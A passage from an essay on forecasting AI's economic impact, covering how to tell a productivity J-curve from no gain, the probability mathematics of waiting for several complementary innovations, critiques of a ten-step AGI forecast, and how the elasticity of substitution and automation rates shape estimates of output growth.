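An experiment with start-ups comes closest to isolating how hard it is for firms to work out what to change. Kim, Kim and Koning (2026), in *Mapping AI into Production*, studied 515 fast-growing start-ups and told a randomly chosen group how other firms had reorganised their production around AI. Those start-ups found 44% more uses for AI than the others, mostly in product development and strategy. Both groups had the same tools and training, so firms had lacked information about how to reorganise. Start-ups have few old procedures to undo, so a large insurer or hospital with the same information might still take years to act on it.

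### Telling a J-curve from no gain

In the table above, the firm whose redesign succeeds and the firm whose redesign fails have identical measured productivity for two years. Success and failure can be just as hard to tell apart in the productivity figures for a whole economy. Ilian Mihov estimates that American total factor productivity fell in 2026, which one would expect either at the bottom of a J-curve or if firms were spending heavily on something that didn't work. Most executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues had seen no effect on productivity in three years, which is also consistent with both explanations.

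Measuring hidden investment could show sooner whether low productivity comes from a reorganisation that is under way. A J-curve requires a lot of this investment, so surveys should measure how many hours staff spend on training and on redesigning their work. If firms spend few hours on either, a reorganisation under way cannot explain low productivity. Spending on data centres doesn't count here, because statisticians already record it as investment. Physical signs also help, like the unfinished goods in the American factories.

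Another approach is to follow firms by the number of years since they adopted AI. Under a J-curve, early adopters should overtake similar firms that waited, and the number of years this takes should be roughly the same in each case. The comparison has to include firms that gave up or closed. McElheran and colleagues found faster growth among survivors, but some of that advantage may come from the worst-hit factories having dropped out of the data.

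Researchers can also compare adopters that have a complement with adopters that lack it. If missing complements are the obstacle, firms with skilled staff or redesigned procedures should improve while the others change little, as with the American hospitals that adopted electronic records. The comparison is more convincing with random assignment, as in the start-up experiment, because well-run firms tend to have both the complements and higher profits.

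Gans wants task-level records of how workers spend their time before and after adoption, and of the quality of the work left to them. Payroll data wouldn't capture the gain when a lawyer spends the same hours giving better advice. It would also help to measure again how many steps in a row AI carries out. Demirer and colleagues expect these chains to lengthen as models improve, and models have improved a great deal since 2025. If people still check nearly every step, the reorganisation has hardly begun, even if surveys show widespread adoption.

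Anyone who explains weak productivity by a J-curve should also say when they expect the curve to turn up. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' figures for computers show that the gap between official and corrected productivity had not closed by 2017, decades after offices began buying them, so the theory alone isn't enough to date the upturn. Without a date, a forecaster could explain away disappointing figures indefinitely.

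## The chance that every complement is ready by a given date

If firms must reorganise before they gain from AI, a forecaster has to estimate when each missing complement will arrive, then combine those estimates to predict when the gain will come. If the impact needs five complements, and each has an even chance of being ready within five years, the wait for all five is likely to be much longer than five years. A forecaster who combines the estimates badly might conclude that the impact is only about five years away.

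### Why the last complement sets the date

Suppose an impact needs n complements, with arrival times T₁, T₂, … Tₙ. It has to wait for the slowest of them, so its date is

T = max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

Suppose also that the arrivals are independent, so that learning when one complement arrived would not change anyone's forecast for the others. Then the chance that all of them are ready by date t is a product:

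P(T ≤ t) = F₁(t) × F₂(t) × … × Fₙ(t)

where Fᵢ(t) is the chance that complement i has arrived by t.

Take five independent complements, each with a median wait of 5 years, and assume that the waits are exponentially distributed. This means that a complement is just as likely to arrive in the coming year however long people have already waited for it. The chance that any one of them has arrived by year t is then 1 − 2^(−t/5). By year 5 that is one half, and the chance that all five have arrived is one half multiplied by itself five times, or about 3%. The median wait for the last one is about 14.7 years. For n complements of this kind with median wait m, the chance that all have arrived reaches q after

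t = −m × log₂(1 − q^(1/n))

With ten complements the median rises to 19.5 years, so doubling the number adds nearly one more median wait.

There may also be several routes to a complement, such as rival inventions that would do the same job. If k independent routes each have a chance F(t) of succeeding by date t, the complement is missing at t only if all of them have failed. Its chance of being ready is therefore 1 − (1 − F(t))^k, which is its factor in the product.

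| How five complements arrive, if every single wait has a median of 5 years | Chance that all are ready by year 5 | Median wait for the last |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 3% | 14.7 years |
| Independently, with two independent routes to each | 24% | 7.4 years |
| All at the same moment (perfect correlation) | 50% | 5 years |
| One after another, each starting only when the previous one is ready | under 0.1% | 33.7 years |

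The latest-arrival rule does not apply to the last row, where the waits come one after another and add up. Parts of the chain from capability to impact work this way, because a firm cannot redesign its work around a product that does not exist yet.

The wait also depends on how uncertain each date is. If each of the five independent complements were equally likely to arrive at any time between year 4 and year 6, the median wait for the last would be only about 5.7 years. A data centre with a construction schedule therefore adds little delay beyond its own date, but an invention or a change in the law, which might take two years or twenty, can add much more.

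This applies to an impact that needs every complement. Many impacts arrive in part before every complement is ready, and for those the rule gives only the date of the full effect.

### An estimate built from ten steps

The best-known use of this reasoning on AI is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), which Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders entered in an Open Philanthropy essay contest. It uses the contest's definition of transformative AGI (artificial general intelligence), roughly AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. This definition is stricter than one that requires only an effect as large as the industrial revolution's, which AI might have while people still did many jobs better or more cheaply.

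They listed ten steps and estimated the chance of each by 2043, assuming that the steps before it had succeeded.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% |
| Firms produce cheap, good robots in quantity | 60% |
| Production of chips and electric power grows enormously | 46% |
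| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| Delay caused by AI itself does not | 90% |
| War does not | 70% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

The second step is included because AI would have only about five years to learn nearly every job if the algorithms arrived in 2038, and some jobs can be learned only by trying things in the real world and waiting for the results. Robots are included because so much work is physical. The last five steps cover only events severe enough to delay transformative AI past 2043, so a war that slowed chip production for a year or two would not count.

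Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated the chance of each step given that the earlier steps had succeeded, so they did not assume that the steps were independent. The chance that A, B and C all happen is always P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B). They say they would have given the growth in chip production a chance far below 46% if they had not assumed that the earlier steps had succeeded. The arithmetic is sound, so any error must be in the list of steps or in the numbers.

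The typical step in their list has a probability of about 58%. If it were 80%, the product would be 11%, and at 90% it would be 35%. They argue that even a 10% chance would require probabilities that seem unreasonably high. When they applied the same steps to the year 2100, they got 41%, which implies about 91% for a typical step, so most of their pessimism is about the date.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

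Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, had criticized this kind of estimate years earlier in a Facebook post. His example was an August 2015 estimate by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to become the Republican presidential nominee. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, or about 2% overall. After Trump had passed four stages, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the other two. Prediction markets put the chance at 74%, and Trump went on to win the nomination.

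Yudkowsky called the pattern the "multiple-stage fallacy" and blamed three errors. First, when people imagine that the early stages have succeeded, they still picture the world much as it is now, although those surprising successes should change their estimates for the later stages. Second, they overlook other ways of reaching the goal. Third, they tend to choose moderate probabilities, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. If an event with a 90% chance is divided into ten stages, each needs a probability of about 99% on average, and few people are willing to assign ten probabilities that high.

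Silver's forecast is weak evidence against the method, because events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen. Yudkowsky's other example was the programmer Jeff Kaufman's estimate for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them). Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that his probabilities were conditional and that he knew of only one plausible route to revival. He agreed that it is hard to properly imagine the early stages having succeeded, but said two examples could not show whether the method usually helps or hurts.

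Kaufman gives the sales funnel as an example of multiplying stages successfully. A company multiplies the share of people who click on an advertisement by the share of those who sign up, and so on, which he says works much better than guessing the final figure. He is probably right, but the company can measure each share from thousands of past customers, and nobody has such measurements for the steps to transformative AI.

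Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answered the objection in their essay. They avoided the crude form of the first error by making their probabilities conditional, but it is harder to say whether they adjusted enough. Their 46% for chips and power is conditional on AI already doing human work for under $25 an hour and cheap robots being on sale. Investors would then have an extraordinary incentive to build chip factories and power stations, so 46% looks low to anyone who thinks money could speed up the building. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think AI good enough to remove such obstacles would come too late to help much before 2043, and this disagreement matters more than the multiplication of the probabilities.

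Multiplying the probabilities of the steps also gives the wrong answer when a larger gain in one step can make up for a smaller gain in another. Suppose AI must become 10,000 times cheaper to run, and better algorithms and better chips each have an independent 50% chance of making it at least 100 times cheaper. If both must reach 100, the chance is 25%. But a 1,000-fold gain from algorithms and a 10-fold gain from chips would also be enough. If each gain is as likely to fall short of 100 by any given factor as to exceed it by that factor, the chance that together they reach 10,000 is 50%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders account for some of these trade-offs by considering a wide range of computing needs, but they account less for trade-offs between steps, such as when a smarter AI could manage with worse robots.

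### Goals with many routes

In *Technology Forecasting*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argues that critics of a technology usually stop once they find one step that might fail. But people seldom care which method works, so the technology fails only if every method fails. Critics could correctly have told the Wright brothers that their methods would never reproduce the flight of a bird, and it would not have mattered. The Manhattan Project simultaneously pursued several difficult ways of producing material for a bomb and needed only one to succeed.

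In the five-complement example, a second route to each complement halves the median wait, from 14.7 years to 7.4. Gwern's argument is therefore strong where the routes are separate. But routes often share a weakness. Two AI companies with different algorithms may buy chips from the same factory, and a fire there would delay them both. His historical cases are also successes, and he notes that money was not a constraint for the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme. Most complements have to compete for money, so people may give up after trying one route.

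Gwern agrees that some steps have no substitute. A law of physics can rule out every route, and in other cases only one procedure seems likely to work. He compares two ways to produce a human genome with many chosen traits. Selecting embryos over many generations in a laboratory requires turning stem cells into eggs and sperm and back again, and the method fails if researchers cannot do that. Building a genome from its chemical parts can use any of several techniques. He expected genome building to arrive first, although embryo selection had a considerable head start.

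Steps without substitutes are probably more common in impact forecasts than in capability forecasts. Engineers can try twenty designs for a chip, but a hospital cannot choose another regulator if the first refuses to approve its software. If just one of the five complements has a single route, the median wait rises from 7.4 years to 8.9. If that complement has a median wait of 20 years, the median wait for the impact is at least 20 years, however many routes the other four have.

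### What has happened to the ten steps

Three and a half years of the forecast's twenty had passed by late 2026, and the ten steps had fared very differently.

The algorithms have improved faster than a 60% chance by 2043 would suggest. Claude, which Levent Alpöge worked with to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, is far more capable than any model available in June 2023. But the step requires algorithms that can learn nearly any job, and AI's progress has been uneven. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a review of the year's evidence by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists both an explosion in AI companies' revenue and AI's continuing struggle to run a business.

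Whether AI can learn faster than people depends on the job. In mathematics, a program such as Lean can check an attempted proof immediately, so a model can practise on huge numbers of problems in parallel. Driving gives slower and more expensive feedback. Google began its driverless-car project in 2009, and in late 2025 its cars still needed help from remote staff. The original worry still applies to jobs like driving, but it has largely gone away for jobs whose results a computer can check.

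Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave the cost step the lowest probability of the ten, which now looks too pessimistic for office work. They based it on their estimate of how much computing the human brain performs, and concluded that computing had to become about 100,000 times more cost-effective. Today's models write reports and software even though computing has not improved nearly that much. Even in 2023, a month's subscription to ChatGPT cost $20, less than one hour of work at the threshold rate. But running many AI agents all day costs much more, and nobody knows the price of AI for the jobs it cannot do yet.

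Robots are the furthest behind. Waymo's cars do one physical job well, but the step requires cheap machines for nearly all physical jobs. The supply of chips and power is growing quickly, and Furman puts spending on American data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year. Doing most of the world's work would still take far more chips and power.

No war, pandemic, depression or law has stopped AI development so far. If the risk were spread evenly over the twenty years, getting through the first three and a half would raise the combined probability of the last five steps from 38% to about 45%. The change is modest because most of the period is still to come.

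If Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had been certain of the first three steps, their total would have been about 10% instead of 0.4%. Progress in software since 2023 is therefore a good reason to think their estimate is much too low, but it would not by itself make transformative AGI by 2043 likely on their own figures. To think it likely, a forecaster also has to believe that robots, chips and power will come quickly, or that some of them are unnecessary.

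### How to tell whether a step is necessary

Describing a step by what it does, rather than how it is usually done, helps test whether a complement is necessary. American factories in 1909 lacked cheap electricity from power companies, but they needed current from any source, and most of it came from their own generators. Purchased power was therefore helpful but not necessary.

The evidence that a complement is unnecessary is stronger if someone has already managed without it. Many Japanese workshops went straight from hand looms to electric ones, so not every workshop had to adopt steam power first. A forecaster could look for firms, countries or trades where AI has had the impact without the complement, and check whether others could do the same.

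Gwern suggests more technical questions. Does any hard limit, such as a law of physics, constrain the whole system? How many ways are there to perform each function, and can people get around a difficult function by redefining the problem or spending more on computing? Can software replace the equipment or people involved? If nobody can think of another way, that is some evidence that the step is necessary, but weaker evidence when the people asked have spent their careers on one method.

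Which steps are necessary also depends on what is being forecast and when the other steps are completed. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders need robots because their definition covers nearly all valuable tasks, but a forecast about software firms would not need them. Their fast-learning step is necessary only if the algorithms arrive late. If the algorithms arrived in 2028, AI that learned no faster than people would have fifteen years to train, and many copies could share what they learned. A step should have a probability close to 100% in scenarios that do not need it.

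A new drug, for example, passes most of these tests. Its makers need evidence of safety that the regulator will accept, each country usually has one regulator, and patients' bodies take time to respond. But a drug has more routes to approval worldwide than in a single country, and Kapoor and colleagues ask whether different procedures could shorten the trials.

### Complements that arrive together

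Many of AI's complements depend on the same things. When investors have money to spend, they pay for chips, power stations, software and staff training at about the same time, and when they lose patience all of these suffer. A forecaster can allow for this by describing a few scenarios and multiplying only within each one:

P(T ≤ t) = the sum over scenarios s of P(s) × F₁(t in s) × F₂(t in s) × … × Fₙ(t in s)

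Suppose money for AI is equally likely to stay plentiful or become scarce. Each of the five complements has a median wait of 2.5 years if money is plentiful and 12 years if it is scarce. Any single complement still has about an even chance of arriving by year 5, as before. But the chance that all five have arrived by then is 12%, four times the figure for independent complements. If four given complements are known to have arrived by year 5, the chance that the fifth has too is 74%, because four arrivals are strong evidence that money is plentiful. Yudkowsky thinks people fail to make this adjustment.

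The median wait for the last complement, however, is about 15 years, slightly longer than if the five were independent. It is about 7 years if money stays plentiful and about 35 if it does not. A common cause therefore makes very early and very late dates more likely, and a forecaster who gives only the median would miss both. The median wait would be shorter only if the cause shortened the waits as well as linking them, for example because money was certain to stay plentiful.

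Complements can also delay each other. Data centres have driven up the price of memory chips, which other equipment also needs, and a shortage of electricians or power could similarly delay other complements. When progress on one complement delays another, the chance of having both can be lower than the product of their separate chances.

AI could be a more powerful common cause than money if it speeds up research, construction and the redesign of firms, because many of the waits would then shorten together. It probably wouldn't shorten waits that depend on a regulator's decision or on how long a patient takes to respond to a drug.

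## How much output rises while some tasks stay scarce

AI could make legal research and programming almost free long before it can rewire an old house or look after a confused patient at night. Output would rise in the meantime, even if the full effect required the last complementary innovation. The size of the early gain depends on how easily people can substitute the cheap work for the scarce work, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma).

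### What σ measures

σ is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Suppose programming becomes 10% cheaper relative to electricians' work. If σ between the two is 2, firms use about 20% more programming for each hour of wiring. If σ is 0.5, they use only about 5% more. When σ is above 1, firms spend a larger share of their budget on an input that gets cheaper, because the extra amount they buy outweighs the lower price. When σ is below 1, the share falls.

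Growth models include σ in a production function, a formula for the output that given amounts of each task will yield. The usual one is

Y = (α₁Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + α₂Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + … + αₙYₙ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where Y is total output, Yᵢ is the amount of task i, and the weights αᵢ add up to 1. In words, output is a kind of average of the amounts of all the tasks, and the lower σ is, the more a small amount of one task pulls the average down.

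In this example, two tasks have equal weights and start at one unit each, so output is 1. The table shows output after the quantity of one task increases while the other stays at one unit.

| σ | 10 times as much of one task | 100 times as much | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | Unlimited |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | Unlimited |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 |

When σ is above 1, enough of one task can make up for any shortage of the other. When σ = 1, the formula becomes Y₁^α₁ × Y₂^α₂ × … × Yₙ^αₙ, and output still grows without limit, but more slowly. When σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so the plentiful task's term shrinks towards zero as its amount grows. Output then approaches a ceiling that depends on the scarce task, which has become a weak link.

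When σ is below 1, most of the gain in output also comes from the first increases in a task. At σ = 0.5, a tenfold increase in one task brings 82% of the extra output that an unlimited increase would. If a forecaster already expects AI to do ten times as much of some task, raising that to a thousand times changes the output forecast little, and the forecast depends far more on which tasks AI can do.

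The idea of weak links comes from Kremer's 1993 theory, in which one badly done task spoils the whole product. That theory concerns quality, which cannot rise above perfect, so excellent work on one task does little to make up for poor work on another. In 2011 the Stanford economist Charles Jones extended the idea to quantities, which have no such limit, by setting σ below 1. He wanted to explain why some countries are so much poorer than others, and argued that problems with one input can sharply reduce output along a whole chain of production. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he applies the same reasoning to AI. He points out that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times as productive, because someone still has to decide what to compute.

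### The gain from unlimited amounts of some tasks

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use this production function to calculate how much output would rise if AI did some tasks in unlimited amounts and nothing else changed. Let A be the tasks that become unlimited and B all the others. Then

Y^((σ−1)/σ) = α_A × Y_A^((σ−1)/σ) + α_B × Y_B^((σ−1)/σ)

If σ is below 1, the A term falls to zero as Y_A becomes unlimited, and the new level of output is

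Y′ = α_B^(σ/(σ−1)) × Y_B

Nobody can look up α_B, but national accounts show how much income each kind of work earns. If A earned a share s of income before the change, B earned the rest, and in competitive markets

1 − s = α_B × (Y_B/Y)^((σ−1)/σ)

Raising both sides to the power σ/(σ−1) turns the right-hand side into Y′/Y, so

Y′/Y = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of US GDP. At σ = 0.5 the exponent is 1, so unlimited software raises output by a factor of 1/0.98, or about 2%, which is one ordinary year of US growth. At σ = 0.3 the gain is less than 1%.

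Jones and Tonetti then consider all the work that people could do remotely on a computer. About two-thirds of GDP goes to labour, and they assume that half of that pays for such work, which makes s one third. Output then rises by a factor of 1.19 at σ = 0.3 (their March 2026 draft gives 1.18), 1.5 at σ = 0.5 and 3.4 at σ = 0.75. The next table applies the formula to these and some larger shares.

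| Share of GDP that becomes unlimited | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| One half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

At 2% growth a year, the American average since 1870, the economy takes about nine years to grow by 19% and about 60 years to grow by a factor of 3.4. Two forecasters who agree that AI will do every cognitive task for free could therefore still differ by half a century of growth because they chose different values of σ. Most of the gains also come late. At σ = 0.5, making the first half of the economy unlimited doubles output, and adding the next 45% multiplies that by ten.

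Jones's article for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* also reports a figure of 19%, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), but there cognitive work accounts for half of the economy's inputs. The formula gives 19% for that share at σ = 0.2, the value that Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) attributes to Jones's recent work. The two calculations therefore agree only because a larger share offsets a lower σ.

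### What the evidence says about σ

Nobody has measured σ across all the tasks of an economy, so Jones and Tonetti rely on a related number that economists have studied for decades, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. When wages rise relative to the cost of machines, firms buy more equipment for the tasks machines already do and also give machines some tasks that people used to do. Estimates of this elasticity include the reassignment of tasks, which σ leaves out, so Jones and Tonetti treat them as an upper limit on σ.

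Sebastian Gechert and colleagues put the elasticity at 0.3 in a 2022 review of earlier studies. Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval found 0.5 to 0.7, and Alwyn Young 0.4 to 0.5. Jones and Tonetti chose 0.3 for their main calculations. The choice matters because, for cognitive work worth a third of GDP, the formula gives a gain of 19% at 0.3 and 158% at 0.7. Gechert's team reached 0.3 only after making large corrections to the published estimates, which averaged about 0.9. They attributed the difference partly to journals' preference for certain results and partly to researchers' methods.

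Computers provide another test. If σ is below 1, a task should earn a smaller share of income as it becomes plentiful. Jones and Tonetti found that the share of US business income paid for the use of computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, while computing power grew enormously. Firms gave computers many new tasks over those years, which should have raised the share, so the fall is fairly good evidence that σ is below 1, though it is harder to tell how far below. The data come from a 2024 release and miss most of the data-centre boom, and the share may now be rising again. A rise would not prove that σ is above 1, since AI is taking over tasks that computers could not do before.

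Some estimates compare kinds of work directly. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, set σ at 0.5, a value that goes back to Anders Humlum's estimate for three broad groups of occupations. They note that other estimates range from below 1 to above it. Charles Jones, a coauthor, has used both 0.3 and 0.5 in papers published six months apart.

The highest values of σ come from the pandemic, when people suddenly did much of their work from home. *Comment on Barnett 2025* describes how Matthew Barnett used that episode to infer how easily tasks that people can do remotely, about 34% of the total, could replace the rest. If AI multiplied the remote workforce by 1,000, output would rise 300-fold at his optimistic σ of 10 and 1.5- to 3-fold at his pessimistic 0.5. But a doctor who sees a patient by video is doing the same task from somewhere else. The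 pandemic showed that many tasks can be done from elsewhere, which is weak evidence that more legal research could make up for too few electricians.

Overall, the evidence favours a σ below 1, probably between 0.2 and 0.7. Within that range, unlimited cognitive work could raise output by the equivalent of about five to nearly fifty years of normal growth.

### What happens when other things adjust

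The formula's results are probably too low because it holds the amount of every other task fixed. If AI did all the cognitive work, the people who used to do it could move into the remaining human work. If they all did, and were as good at it as the people already there, twice as many people would be doing that work with the same equipment. Output would then rise by 48% instead of 19% at σ = 0.3, and by 100% instead of 50% at σ = 0.5. New equipment would raise output further.

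Real workers could not move that easily. In the data that Korinek and colleagues use, only about one in seven people who find a job switch between cognitive and non-cognitive occupations. In their most extreme scenario, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed in 2030. The original formula is therefore more accurate than the version with moving workers for the first few years, but less accurate later.

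Substitution also becomes easier with time. A hospital that gained unlimited diagnosis could do little more in the first year, because its wards, staff and licences would be the same. Over twenty years, it might treat more patients at home and need fewer wards. Estimates of how firms respond over a few years don't capture such changes. Jones and Tonetti would describe many of them as the automation of further tasks, which their model treats separately. Such automation raises s without changing σ.

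Another objection is that the model has a fixed list of necessary tasks, while new goods and methods can make a task unnecessary. Streaming, for example, removed the need to hand a film over a shop counter. Jones and Tonetti handle this by defining tasks broadly. Farmers have tilled the soil by hand, then with an ox and a plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor, and the model treats these as different ways of doing the same task. Handing over a film and streaming it are likewise two ways of getting it to a viewer. This answer works, but it makes σ depend on how broadly the economist defines a task. Narrowly defined tasks are easier to replace with one another, so evidence about narrow tasks cannot be applied to broad ones.

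Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that the model has either a person or a machine do each task, so machines never help people with the scarce ones. An electrician with an AI assistant might find a fault sooner even though the AI cannot touch the wires, and a forecast that counts only the tasks AI can take over would miss that gain. In the formula, once the cognitive tasks are unlimited, output rises in proportion to the scarce tasks, and people do about half of those by value while equipment does the rest. If AI made the people 10% more productive, output at σ = 0.3 would rise by nearly 5%, on top of the 19% from unlimited cognitive work.

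Bayesian Investor argues that σ stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link. This is consistent with the formula, in which the gain becomes unlimited for every σ above zero as s approaches 100%. Bayesian Investor expects robots to reach that stage by about 2030, with energy and similar limits then becoming the constraint. Conversable Economist notes that AI will not create more land or natural resources, which also earn a share of income. Whether human labour ever stops being the weak link depends on how quickly people automate the scarce tasks.

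### Acemoglu's estimate and its rivals

The best-known estimate of AI's effect on the economy hardly depends on σ. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2025, first circulated in 2024) uses a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978. If a task becomes slightly cheaper, total factor productivity rises by the saving multiplied by the task's share of GDP. For small savings, this holds for any value of σ, provided the economy uses its resources efficiently and so puts the freed labour to equally valuable use.

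Acemoglu drew on earlier research to estimate that AI could help with about 20% of American work tasks and that firms would find it profitable to use on 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. He assumed that AI would cut the labour cost of each of these tasks by 27%, and that labour was a little over half of total cost. On these assumptions, total factor productivity would rise by about 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. GDP would rise somewhat more because firms would also invest, and MIT Sloan reports his estimate of that rise as about 1%.

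Higher estimates followed within months. In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) applied Acemoglu's formula to their own reading of the evidence and got about 0.7 points a year, ten times his estimate. When they instead treated AI as comparable to past technological revolutions, they got 0.8 to 1.3 points. At the OECD, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) studied 65 American industries in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* and estimated up to 0.9 points a year. SUERF's *Macroeconomic Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 Economies* summarises their work on the G7, in which they project an extra 0.4 to 1.3 points of labour productivity growth for countries with many jobs in finance and technology, such as the United States, depending on how fast firms adopt AI.

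The OECD team also allowed for weak links between industries. If AI makes legal services cheap and σ between industries is below 1, people spend a smaller share of their income on legal services, and slow-growing industries make up more of the economy. The team found that this shift, called the Baumol effect, would reduce the gains only a little over ten years, but it matters more over longer periods. Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, estimates that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035 but only 3.7% by 2075, because such shifts reduce its effect on growth. Arnon thinks AI could substantially affect 40% of GDP, so a high estimate of exposure does not guarantee a high estimate of output.

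The estimates built on Acemoglu's formula differ mainly in how many tasks AI can do, how widely people use it for them, and how much they save each time. Korinek and colleagues published all three numbers for their scenarios, so they can be compared with Acemoglu's. Multiplying across each row gives the approximate gain in total factor productivity.

| | Tasks AI can affect | Share of those done with AI | Saving on each | Labour's share | Gain |
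|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, after ten years | 20% | 23% | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.7% |
| Korinek and colleagues, mid-2026 | 14% | 10% | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.3% |
| Modest scenario, 2030 | 20% | 20% | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.7% |
| Substantial scenario, 2030 | 30% | 40% | 0.45 | 0.60 | 3.2% |
| Extreme scenario, 2030 | 50% | 60% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 14% |

The savings in the last four rows are given as logarithms, so 0.30 means the cost falls by about 26% and 0.80 means it falls by about 55%. GDP rises by more than productivity because firms also add equipment. In the three scenarios, GDP ends up 1.6%, 8.3% and 32% higher than it would be without AI. The paper gives no probabilities for the scenarios. Its publisher, the Anthropic Institute, is part of a company that sells AI.

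Acemoglu's assumptions are almost the same as those of the modest scenario, except that he expected the result in the mid-2030s. They now look too cautious. In the table's mid-2026 row, AI has already delivered nearly half of his ten-year gain, and surveys suggest a larger effect. In August 2026 American workers estimated that generative AI saved them 2.1% of their working hours. Multiplying that by labour's 60% share of income gives a productivity gain of about 1.3%, nearly twice what Acemoglu expected in a decade. His evidence on savings also came from early chatbots, which could do far less than today's models.

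The higher estimates, of 0.7 to 0.9 points a year, do not match the record so far either. They imply more productivity growth in a single year than the roughly half a percentage point in total that Furman attributes to AI since 2019. His figure may be lower than the 1.3% from surveys because workers overestimate the time they save, or spend it on things that add little to output. Hulten's theorem assumes that they use this time productively. The higher estimates could still prove right for the decade if AI use deepens, but only with several years of much faster gains than anyone has yet measured.

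*Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that the formula also leaves out some of the most important ways AI could affect the economy, above all by speeding up research. This is a fair criticism of any estimate that claims to cover all of AI's effects, but it matters less for the next few years. Korinek and colleagues included AI's effect on research and found that it raised productivity by well under 1% by 2030, even in their extreme scenario. However, they did not let new ideas speed up automation, and they describe their result as probably a lower bound.

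The value of σ makes little difference to any of these scenarios. In the extreme one, using the full production function instead of simple multiplication gives a productivity gain of about 13% at σ = 0.5 and 12% at σ = 0.3. The difference is small because AI does less than a fifth of the economy's work in that scenario, and each use still costs nearly half as much as before. Up to that point, better estimates of how many tasks AI does and how much it saves will improve a forecast more than a better estimate of σ. σ becomes decisive when AI does a large part of the economy's work at almost no cost, or when the people it displaces cannot move to the work that is still scarce.

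## How quickly the scarce tasks themselves are automated

At σ = 0.3, unlimited cognitive work would raise output by no more than 19% if electricians, nurses and teachers went on working as before. Over twenty or thirty years, machines will probably take over some of their work too, and each task they take over raises that limit. Forecasters who agree about σ can still expect very different growth in the 2040s if they disagree about how quickly this happens. To address this question, Jones and Tonetti estimated how fast machines have taken over tasks in the United States since 1950, then built a model that carries the process forward.

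### What automation has added since 1950

In their framework, a firm gives a task to a machine once the machine does it more cheaply than a person. At the moment of the switch the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The saving comes in later years, because machines keep improving at the task and people mostly don't. Jones and Tonetti doubt, for example, that a graduate without a computer is much better at inverting matrices today than in 1950. For the whole economy this gives

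productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machines' improvement − people's improvement)

where the baseline combines people's own improvement with everything else that automation does not explain. In American private business since 1950, they estimate, machines improved at their tasks by 3.6 percentage points a year more than people did at theirs. Capital earned 35% of income on average, so automation added 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.3 points a year. Total factor productivity grew by 1.2% a year, which leaves a baseline of about −0.1.

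Automation would have contributed less and less to growth if machines had been limited to the tasks they did in 1950. When σ is below 1, a task that becomes cheap earns a smaller share of income, so improvements in those machines would have affected a shrinking part of the economy. Jones and Tonetti calculate that capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero by 2023, compared with the actual 42%, and that private business would have lost 87% of its productivity growth. Farming would have lost only 28%, partly because capital earns a much larger share of its income. If automation had stopped in 1987 instead, retail and software would have lost half of their later growth and the computer industry 20%.

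For this calculation, they needed the share of tasks that machines performed in each decade. Nobody collects such figures, so they asked ChatGPT. One prompt requested a list of about 100 tasks that were essential to an industry in 1950 and still are today. Another asked it to estimate how far machines had taken over each task in one year of each decade. The estimates for private business averaged 33% in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023, so people lost about 1.7% of their remaining tasks each year.

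In their January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. The March draft includes a test of how much the results depend on it. If tasks moved to machines at half the estimated rate, the machines' advantage falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and nearly all productivity growth comes from the baseline. Stopping automation in 1950 would then have slowed productivity growth very little. The list of tasks may also be biased, because it leaves out work that did not exist in 1950, such as repairing computers. If people moved mostly into new kinds of work, the 81% is too high.

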